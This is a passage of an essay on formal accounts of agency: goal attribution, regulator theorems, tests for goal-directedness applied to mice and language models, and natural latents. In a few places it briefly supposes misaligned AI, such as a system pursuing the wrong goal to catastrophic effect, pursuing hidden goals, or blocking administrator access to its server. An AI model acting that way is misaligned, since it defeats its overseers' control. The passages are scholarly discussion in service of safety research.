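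In such an environment for the working thermostat, a "correct" response might be whatever that thermostat would do. Each correct response would bring a one-in-two chance of success, and the first wrong one would end all further chances. A thermostat that always responds correctly is then certain to succeed eventually, while one that makes its first mistake on the third response has only two chances and succeeds 75% of the time. The same construction works for the broken thermostat, but not for random behaviour. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, at least one of the behaviours in it must do just as well.

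McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for the idea that agents behave in some special way that would identify them. In the more technical *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. But the goal in this construction amounts to "do exactly what I do". The observer has to know the behaviour before she can state the goal, so it is no more useful for prediction than the lectern's desire to stay put. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that such goals would often help to explain a real agent, and say that their framework can't yet rank one reading above another.

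They suspect that the answer lies in the limits of real systems. Suppose a driver has to leave the road at the second of two identical junctions and can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first junction, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off with 50% probability at each junction gives him a 25% chance of leaving at the right one, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So when memory is limited, the best strategy can require randomness.

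The beliefs in these readings can also differ from what a person in the same position would believe. Suppose a system's first move has a 90% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the system ends up in room X, and if it fails, in room Y. The system can't tell the rooms apart. Action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y. Only one success counts, so the system should always choose B. An observer who interprets its behaviour after the first move can describe the system as certain that it is in Y, although a person who knew the set-up would put the chance at 10%.

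### What a thermostat can "know" about a room

The "good regulator" theorem that Virgo and colleagues published in 2025 combines goals with internal states. In this theorem the observer supplies the model, whereas Wentworth's regulator theorem concerned what an optimal regulator has to store. The observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states of system and environment that count as success. For a thermostat, the good set might be every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C.

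Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off if it reads 23° or more, and on if it reads 21° or less. Starting at 21° with the heater on, the room warms to 22° and 23°, cools to 22° and 21°, and repeats this for ever. The cycle contains four combinations: on at 21°, on at 22°, off at 23° and off at 22°. Virgo and colleagues call such a collection a *regulating set*, $R$, because the system never leaves it and it lies entirely within the good set. They define the belief assigned to a thermostat in state $x$ as

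$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\},$$

the set of room temperatures $y$ that occur with that state. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 21° or 22°. After another minute of heating, the room must be at 22° or 23°. A reading of 23° rules out 22° and switches the heater off, and the belief assigned to "off" is 22° or 23°. That is less precise than the thermostat could be, but it doesn't exclude the truth. The theorem allows a belief to lose information in this way.

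Another observer could choose the largest possible regulating set, which contains every temperature from 19° to 24° with the heater on and from 20° to 25° with it off. She would assign vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat in the same room. Both readings are consistent, and under both, the thermostat reliably achieves the goal.

The theorem applies to every successful regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief assigned to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take that belief seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. A thermostat stuck on is like the doorstop. In the room described above, it would heat the air past 25°, so no regulating set exists and it fails. In a draughtier room that settled at 20°, it would succeed, with a model that never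 changes. Once someone has chosen the range from 19° to 25°, the room's heat loss determines whether the stuck thermostat succeeds.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that the observer has to choose the system's boundary, its goal and how it is supposed to achieve that goal, but that the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. They suggest that researchers might remove the observer by studying every possible set of choices together, or by scoring some choices as better than others. A third option is to follow the theorists of living systems and define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists. Staying in that set would be demanding for a bacterium, but a thermostat could do it even in a freezing room. Virgo and colleagues describe it as a challenge to explain mathematically how a living thing maintains its own organisation,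 and they do not attempt it in the paper.

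## A mouse on a grid: testing for agency by prediction and intervention

McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic behaviour fits some goal, so finding a goal that fits a system is no evidence that the system is an agent. Better evidence would be that the goal predicts the system's behaviour better than rival explanations do, or that the system still pursues the goal when its surroundings change. Between 2018 and 2024, three groups with members at the AI company DeepMind turned these ideas into formal tests, all starting from Dennett's intentional stance.

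### Ten trials with a piece of cheese

Suppose an experimenter puts a mouse at a junction and tosses a coin to decide whether the cheese goes on the left or the right. Over ten trials, the mouse turns towards the cheese nine times. Someone who thinks it turns at random gives its exact sequence of turns a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Someone who thinks that it wants the cheese, and turns the right way 90% of the time, gives the same sequence a probability of about 0.039. The second person's prediction is better by a factor of

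$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx 40 .$$

A third person thinks the mouse has no goal and turns to the side with the smell, making a mistake one time in ten. In this maze the smell always comes from the side with the cheese, so this person's prediction matches the goal-based one on every trial, and this person also arrives at 0.039. More trials in the same maze would not distinguish between the two explanations.

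A different maze could distinguish the goal from the smell rule. The experimenter crosses the corridors so that each opening leads to the chamber on the opposite side, while the smell still drifts straight through a wire mesh. She gives the mouse time to learn the new layout and runs ten more trials. If the mouse now turns away from the smell nine times out of ten, the result has a probability of 0.039 under the goal, as before, and about one in a billion under the smell rule. The goal predicts the result better by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. If the mouse still turns towards the smell nine times, the smell rule predicts better by the same factor.

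A mouse could still pass this test by following a rule. It would do well in both mazes if it repeated whichever turn, relative to the smell, had recently led to food. Another maze might rule that out but not a more elaborate rule. Eventually the remaining rules are so flexible that "it follows a rule" and "it wants the cheese" may no longer be competing explanations.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation using Bayes' rule. A *device* hypothesis specifies directly how a system responds to its inputs, as the smell rule does. An *agent* hypothesis specifies something the system is trying to maximise, and the observer works out the responses from that. If $x$ is the series of inputs, $y$ is the series of outputs and the observer starts with even odds, then

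$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)} .$$

Here $M_g$ is the average probability of the outputs under the agent hypotheses, weighted by how plausible the observer finds each hypothesis beforehand, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device hypotheses. An observer whose only device hypothesis is a coin flip assigns a 98% probability to the mouse in the original maze being an agent. That probability is 50% if her only device hypothesis is the smell rule.

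The paper tests the formula on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one square at a time. The agent hypotheses are that the triangle wants to reach one of the four balloons. The device hypotheses are that it chooses each move from its previous move and whatever is in the square ahead, which still allows hundreds of trillions of different rules. The likelihoods reported in the paper give these odds:

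| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

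The triangle that seemed to switch goals counts as an agent only because the observer allowed for agents that do so. Without that assumption, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to one. For the random path, the device explanation wins even though guessing uniformly among the four moves would have predicted the path better than either set of hypotheses did, because the formula has no option for "neither".

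Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat near the borderline, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is far from the borderline. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This holds even though the network reacts only to the current position, without searching ahead.

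### Changing what an action does

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent that wants to stop the water. They define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

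Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three, on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with 75% probability and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. Changing either the ice or the usual place of the cheese reverses the best choice, and changing both restores it:

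| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

The experimenter changes only the ice, gives the mouse many trials to learn about the change, and checks whether it has started choosing the other side. She then does the same with the cheese. A rock would fail this test, and so would a mouse that always goes right.

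She also wants to know whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about being on the right-hand square, so she makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square will still adjust to them. Finally, she removes all the effects of the mouse's choice. If its choices still change when she alters the cheese or the ice, it isn't changing them for the sake of an outcome.

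Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, given several assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best option and learn about every change. Another excludes some ordinary situations, such as a robot helping a person, because the procedure counts two agents who share a single goal as one.

Surprisingly, a thermostat alone fails the test. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. Similarly, many AI programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning fail the test once finished, though their training processes pass. By this reasoning, a single *E. coli* cell probably fails too if its chemistry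 can't reverse its response to sugar, though a population evolving over many generations might pass. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight rather than a defect, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

### The gain over a uniform guess

Passing or failing is a crude result for something that seems to come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score instead, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Given a candidate goal, the observer predicts that the system will tend to choose actions that serve it, and assumes as little else as possible. For a single decision with $n$ available actions, the prediction is

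$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big),$$

where $s$ is the situation, $d$ is an action and $U$ measures how well the outcome meets the goal. The number $\beta$ represents competence. At zero the prediction is a uniform guess, and as $\beta$ grows the prediction approaches perfect play. The observer picks the $\beta$ that best predicts the system's actual behaviour $\pi$, and the score is the improvement over a uniform guess:

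$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big].$$

For a mouse with two possible directions, the score ranges from 0 to 0.69, which is one bit in natural logarithms. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. At 90% it scores 0.37, which adds up to 3.68 over ten trials. This matches the original maze, where the factor of 40 is $e^{3.68}$. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is no more likely to be an accident than always finding it. The smell rule gets the same score as a real interest in cheese, since the formula depends only on behaviour in the maze where the observer runs the test.

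MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a windy four-by-ten grid where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without going over a cliff. Perfect play scored 37.8. When they widened the goal to three squares, perfect play scored only 16.8, because more routes would have reached the goal by luck. They also ran a version that searches for the goal that best fits the agent's behaviour. It scored between 32 and 36 however wide the real goal was, because the agent always went for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fit its behaviour well.

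The search made a much bigger difference when the agent took a random action a tenth of the time. The real goal scored only 2.4, while the best-fitting goal scored 26. This is probably partly because the formula treats serious mistakes as rarer than harmless ones, whereas a random action was just as likely to send the agent over the cliff as to be a harmless mistake. Orseau and colleagues assumed instead that an agent is equally likely to make any mistake. An observer therefore needs a theory of how agents make mistakes as well as what they want.

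MEG also can't always distinguish ends from means. On the ice, the mouse's choice affects its chance of getting cheese only through its position. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one, so the mouse looks at least as goal-directed about its square as about the cheese. They see this as an advantage, because a system with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, which means the evidence is available before the week is over.

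### What the observer has to supply

None of the tests works without choices by the observer, and the choices differ:

| | Agent or device | Response to changed effects | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | The system's inputs and outputs | Everything relevant, including how each variable depends on the others | The decisions and the outcomes they might serve |
| Candidate goals | A list, with a weight for each | Any variable in the model | One goal, or a family of goals to search |
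| Baseline | The best mix of device hypotheses | The same system before the change | A uniform guess over the available actions |
| Range of situations | Those observed | Those the experimenter can create | Those in the environment where the system runs |

The choice of variables affects the verdict most. If the observer leaves the cheese out of the model, the mouse on the ice still responds to changes that affect its position, so position counts as its goal. Kenton and colleagues' method also requires the observer to label some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that this labelling is arbitrary, because the same mouse passes with the labels and fails without them. But their own measure also depends on the choice of variables. Every deterministic behaviour gets the top score if the outcome is the mouse's own movement, as in McGregor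 and colleagues' theorem, and a system's score can be misleadingly low if nobody measures what it really pursues.

The score also depends on which actions are listed as available. Dennett's lectern gets the full 0.69 for the goal of staying where it is if someone lists its options as "stay" and "leave". It gets zero if they list only what a lectern can do, because that leaves one option.

### Would the score survive a Martian?

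Nozick's Martians, who predict people by physics alone, could presumably predict mice the same way. A Martian would foresee all ten turns in the original maze, including the mistake, so his physical prediction gives the sequence a probability of 1. In the comparison of agents and devices, the goal now gives the sequence a probability 26 times lower than the physics does, and the probability that the mouse is an agent drops to about 4%. If the mouse had made no mistakes, a goal that predicted every turn with certainty would tie with the physics, and the probability that the mouse is an agent would be 50%. In both cases, the physical prediction removes the evidence for agency.

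Orseau and colleagues identify a similar effect for an observer who doesn't know the physics but has unlimited computing power. Suppose she gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit in its description. She can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a general-purpose planning program to the device's description. Because that program has a fixed length, the evidence for an agent can't exceed a fixed limit, however long she watches. If she also penalises hypotheses that take a long time to compute, the limit becomes much looser. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the weights could depend on the observer's computing limits and background knowledge. The result would then openly depend on the observer.

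The Martian gets the same MEG score for the mouse as anyone else, 0.37 per trial, because the baseline is a uniform guess however well he could predict the mouse by other means. The score is the same even though he has no use for what it measures, which fits Dennett's mild realism better than Soto's account.

An observer's computing power also doesn't affect whether the mouse would choose the other side if the ice changed. The Martian could calculate the answer, while a human has to run the trials, but they would agree. Their results could still differ if they chose different variables or considered different changes. For instance, a human who can only move the cheese could miss that the mouse ignores changes in the ice.

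### Why the pattern should hold next time

Many arguments about AI risk depend on what a system will do in situations unlike any people have seen. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Dennett's idea cannot support such arguments by itself. A common argument is that an advanced AI could cause human extinction because it will pursue the wrong goal. If "it has a goal" means only that treating it as an agent predicts its behaviour, the evidence for that comes from situations in which humans did not go extinct. Shah asked why the predictions should stay reliable in a situation where extinction is possible. He thought the reason had to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, trends in the behaviour of similar systems, or what kinds of solution its training favours.

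After ten trials in the original maze, an observer can have excellent evidence that "it wants the cheese" predicts the mouse's turns, but no idea what the mouse will do when the corridors cross. If she knew that a few nerve cells connected the smell receptors on each side directly to the legs, and that nothing in the mouse could alter these connections, she could predict that it would fail in the second maze without having to build that maze. Another commenter gave the example of a metal ball that seems to have a goal because a magnet controls it. Anyone who knows about the magnet can predict when the ball will stop seeming to have a goal.

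The essay's author replied that the intentional stance need not be limited to situations people have already observed, since one can require a description in terms of goals to predict behaviour in new situations too. Such a description will probably have to reflect the processes that produce the behaviour, which requires further assumptions about the system's design. In the author's view, these assumptions explain why the stance works but do not replace it as an account of what people mean by "agent". The exchange ended in agreement, and I see no remaining conflict, because knowledge of the mechanism gives a reason to trust the predictions that the stance defines.

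MacDermott and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own measure. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if a difference in one move at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest that real goals, unlike accidental ones, might still predict behaviour after the surroundings change. They also suggest that finding the algorithm inside a system could reveal which goals are real, but in 2024 they thought research into the inner workings of neural networks was too immature for this.

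### From mice to language models

By 2025 researchers were applying these ideas to language models, where two difficulties are worse than for mice. A score based on the text a model produces means little, because the text is the model's own action. A model may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, rather than because it isn't trying.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with the second difficulty by changing the baseline. It defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities. The evaluation first measures those abilities separately, then calculates how well a model with those abilities could do on a task that combines them, and compares this with the model's actual performance.

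Suppose a mouse with a poor nose can identify which side the cheese is on only 70% of the time, and it finds the cheese in 70% of trials. Its MEG score is 0.08 out of a possible 0.69, the same as that of a mouse with a perfect nose that succeeds 70% of the time, even though only the first mouse is doing as well as its abilities allow.

The evaluation tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and most were not fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025, so the finding may not apply to current ones. The finding also depends on a goal that someone chose. A model that neglects its task could be pursuing another goal that nobody measured.

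Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measurement can be objective, because a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples support this less than they seem to. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good, so a cheese-seeking mouse and a wandering one behave alike. They grant that both mice get a MEG score of zero, but add that zero is the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but the score measures evidence for a goal, and behaviour in a maze without cheese provides none.

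They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that whether the mouse is goal-directed then depends on how someone models its choices. MEG is also zero here, as long as the goal treats all outcomes as equally good. If someone decides that falling in sooner is better, they have changed the goal, so the score can change too.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger argument about how finely to describe a goal. They ask how anyone could distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They raise the same question about a language model that might be trying to stop people from gaining administrator access to the server it runs on.

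The ten trials already have this problem. If they all took place on a Tuesday, "it wants cheese" and "it wants cheese on Tuesdays" predict them equally well. A trial on Saturday would distinguish between these two hypotheses, but countless others would remain. Each pair of hypotheses predicts different behaviour in some possible situation, so there may be a fact about which is right, but no finite series of trials can establish all such facts. This shows that behaviour underdetermines the goal, which is a weaker claim than that the goal depends on the observer.

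A further argument, from Rajcic and Søgaard, is that goal-directedness becomes intractable to measure when systems respond to each other. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese, and one sees the other move away from it. The second mouse could be bluffing or have a bad nose. To decide which, the first has to model the second, which may be modelling the first. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They suggest instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. The difficulty is real for an observer with limited computing power, but as they say, a phenomenon that nobody can measure may still exist. Kenton's method does allow for decision rules that depend on each other, although it would count two mice with one shared goal as a single agent.

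The problem of description also remains when researchers look inside the system. One approach trains a classifier to recognise goal-directed models from their internal activity, using example models that differ in how often they received feedback during training. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the classifier still has to distinguish one goal from a slightly more detailed one, and that its users can only hope it generalises from the examples.

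More recent work combines observing behaviour, altering the surroundings and examining internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests whether a language model agent has the abilities a task requires, then changes the environment and adds further goals. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that were only steps towards another goal. It was sensitive to the task's difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

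The first result is the kind of evidence Shah asked for, within the range of changes tested, because describing the agent by its goal still worked when its surroundings changed. The irrelevant cues are more like the smell in the maze. If something that merely looks like a goal affects what the agent does, its assigned goal does not fully explain its behaviour, even where the two usually coincide.

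The researchers also used *probes*, simple models trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. They looked for information relevant to the goal before and after the agent reasoned about its task. A probe can find information that the agent never uses. To learn whether the agent uses it, someone would have to alter the network's activity and see whether the agent's choices change, much as the experimenter altered the ice.

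## Two models that make the same predictions

Researchers who use a probe have to decide in advance which concept to look for, and the network may not use that concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the more general worry that two models can agree on every possible observation and still explain those observations in completely different terms. Wentworth and Lorell worked out conditions under which this can't happen.

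The conditions concern *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain the data but nobody observes directly. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of tulips and sunflowers, where observers record only each plant's height and flower colour. Across the whole sample, height and colour are closely related, because the sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips are short and red. Within either species, height doesn't help to predict colour, so species is a latent variable that accounts for the whole relation. An observer can also work out a plant's species from its height or colour alone.

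### The theorem and its proof

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the data, such as height and colour, and let $\Lambda$ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call $\Lambda$ a *natural latent* if

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The condition on the left, *mediation*, means that the two parts are independent for anyone who knows $\Lambda$. The condition on the right, *redundancy*, means that someone could calculate $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

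Suppose Alice and Bob have different models that give the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each model's latent variable makes them independent. By the theorem, if Alice's latent also meets the redundancy condition, it must be a function of Bob's. Bob may have his own words for plants, or a much more detailed classification, but anyone who knew how he had classified a plant could work out its species.

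The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given any one value of Bob's latent, height and colour are independent, so the species calculated from height is independent of the species calculated from colour. But the two calculations always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore corresponds to a single species.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. If Alice's latent must be a function of any latent Bob could use, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and, by the same argument, of $X_2$ alone. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other.

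Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. For example, if one part of the data is the number on a red die and the other is the total of both dice, the two parts share 0.69 bits of information. A total of 7 can occur with any red number, so only a constant can always be calculated from either part alone, and a constant can't explain the relation between them. If Alice explained the data with the red die and Bob with the total, they would agree on every prediction, but neither could always work out the other's latent.

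### Half the flips of a coin

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly. Write $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$ for Alice's and Bob's latents. In a slightly sharper form than Wentworth and Lorell's, the bound on the error is

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda^B)+H(\Lambda^A\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda^A\mid X_2).$$

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's. The terms on the right are the information that the two parts still share given Bob's latent, and the uncertainty about Alice's latent given each part alone. If all three terms on the right are small, Alice's latent is almost a function of Bob's.

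Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, nearly all from coins so close to fair that either side could come up more often. Bob's latent is the bias, and given the bias, the batches are exactly independent. The general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits.

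The bias itself is a more useful latent than the majority. Divide a record of 1,000 flips into two halves of 500, and let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the fractions of heads in each. Either one gives the bias to within about 0.02. Now suppose Bob uses some quite different latent that also makes the halves independent. Given its value, $F_1$ and $F_2$ vary independently, so if either varied much they would often be far apart. In fact they are usually close, and

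$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(F_1\mid\Lambda^B)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(F_2\mid\Lambda^B)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(F_1-F_2)^2\big]=\frac{1}{1500}.$$

Anyone who knew Bob's latent could therefore predict either fraction with a typical error of at most 0.026, compared with 0.018 for someone who knew the true bias. So Bob's latent has to contain nearly the same number, whatever he calls it.

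Whether one part of the record is enough to recover the bias depends on how the record is divided. If each flip is its own part, no part is enough, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. In a similar example with 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell rely on a weaker condition, that any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias. But their bound on the error grows with the number of parts, so they recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

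### Two regions of a gas

In a gas, temperature takes the place of the bias. Suppose Alice and Bob know how much argon a box holds but not how hot it is. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the positions and velocities of all the atoms in two well-separated cubic millimetres. At 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, each region contains about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ atoms, enough for their speeds to determine the temperature to about a millionth of a degree. Wentworth and Lorell expect chaos to make the detailed states of distant regions almost independent given the temperature. They offer this as an intuition and do not calculate the error.

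If they are right, any model that accounts for the relation between the two regions must contain the temperature in some form. An alien physicist's model that tracks only the average energy per atom would meet this requirement. If Alice and Bob didn't know how much gas was in the box either, the regions would also share its density, so the natural latent would be temperature and density together, which determine the pressure.

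The two parts can also be the same system at different times. If some features of the system last through the interval and chaos scrambles everything else, the lasting features are an approximate natural latent. An exact natural latent between a record of past readings and a record of future ones is the same as a causal state, but it exists only if the future readings alone would also reveal that state.

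### What Alice and Bob must already share

Alice and Bob have the same observables, divide them into the same parts and agree on how likely every combination is. Under these conditions, the theorem removes the dependence on how each of them builds a model.

It doesn't remove the dependence on sensors. *A visual guide to natural latents* stresses that a latent is natural only relative to a set of data, and that if someone painted all the world's tulips blue, the model would have to change. An observer who measured the tulips' height but not their colour would have no relation between height and colour to explain.

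The observables can be only part of what each person can measure. Jaynes's two chemists can both measure the temperature of distant parts of a box of argon, so the theorem can apply to those measurements even though only the later chemist can distinguish A1 from A2. The later chemist's model must still determine the temperature that the earlier chemist uses. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to survive in a future theory. However, the earlier chemist couldn't learn the distinction between the two kinds of argon from the shared measurements.

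### Who divides the data into parts

Changing how data is divided into parts can create a natural latent where there was none. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in separate rooms. If each coin is one part of the data, the parts are independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. But the same tosses could instead be recorded as the number of heads (0, 1 or 2) and the difference between the coins (−1, 0 or 1, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0). You can tell from either number whether the coins match. Given that fact, the two numbers are independent, so "the coins match" is an exact natural latent of the new record.

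In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner criticised Wentworth's earlier theorems for depending on the choice of variables in this way. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, because causes act locally. Variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space would make no sense, and an agent's senses wouldn't normally supply data in that form. People can still describe a single patch in different ways, but this doesn't change what it shares with other patches. On this view, the right variables are the two coins rather than the number of heads.

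One of the critics was not convinced, because physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. This description is reasonable even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. Small changes of description in overlapping neighbourhoods can also add up to a change that mixes distant variables.

Wentworth's reply seems strong for a gas, where the parts are regions of space and atoms interact only at short range. Even there, someone has to choose regions large enough to estimate the temperature well. Locality helps less with the flowers, because height and colour belong to the same plant, and treating them as separate parts is a decision about how to describe plants.

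### Almost the same predictions

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it is less tolerant of differences between the two models' predictions. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty.

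Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is still a large disagreement, because each of them is practically certain that the other is wrong. A commenter on the post thought it reasonable for people who expect such different worlds to use different concepts. A little evidence would also resolve the disagreement. If Bob compared the first 60 bits of input and output and they all matched, he would have to put the odds that the channel copies its input at about 1,000 to 1.

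The post considers using a different measure of distance, or assuming a single true distribution that both observers are trying to learn. It also finds better-behaved natural latents for the same channel. Alice and Bob still disagree about the probability of each value, but agree to within about 100 bits on what it implies about the data. The post leaves open whether this works in general.

### Finite data and a proof that failed

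The theorems that Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised in 2023 applied mostly to infinite limits. They objected to this, and Wentworth agreed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shared Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that any capable mind would use, had a similar objection. He wanted an account that covered ordinary things such as windows, and "there are only finitely many windows!" He spent a long time trying to get a finite version of one of the results. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems on natural latents largely answer the objection, since they cover a finite number of parts and give the error in bits.

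Soares also objected to a theorem about when a short summary of a large system leads to a simple mathematical description. He thought it assumed the thing that most needed explaining, that short summaries exist so often. Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. The 2025 paper shows what follows if a natural latent exists and gives a condition for its existence, but the gap remains because the paper gives no reason to expect windows or trees to meet that condition.

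Another difficulty is that neither part determines some latents exactly. No finite number of flips determines a coin's bias exactly, so the bias fails the redundancy condition as the theorem states it. The bias comes closer to meeting a looser condition, which requires that someone who knows one part would learn little more about the latent from the other. The first 500 flips give about 3.9 bits of information about the bias, and the next 500 add half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets the looser condition *stochastic* and one that meets the stricter condition *deterministic*.

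In August 2025 they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". It claimed to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one whose error is at most a small multiple of the stochastic one's. Alfred Harwood, who invented the pixel game, and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof before finding that one step could produce unlimited error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they say they still believe the claim. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one.

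In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He produced it with help from language models and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof shows that the error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, a limit that contributors later lowered to 96. One of them reports that the true factor is at least 1.948.

For the coin, the errors of the bias add up to about one bit, so a factor of 96 guarantees only that some deterministic latent has errors of at most 96 bits. The two halves of the record share just 3.4 bits, so a latent that never changes already does better. A factor close to 2 would give a useful guarantee. The failed proof doesn't affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, which uses the stricter condition throughout.

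A single latent is also a crude way to describe most things. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains a theory by Sam Eisenstat that allows a separate latent for each subset of the observations. Its example is 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. Each cluster has a latent that gives its centre, and so does each group. In the ideal case, any single observation that a latent influences is enough to recover that latent. Two models that meet this standard must agree on each latent taken together with the more general ones above it. Wentworth and Lorell's result for two natural latents is a special case.

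### What a model contains and what a system uses

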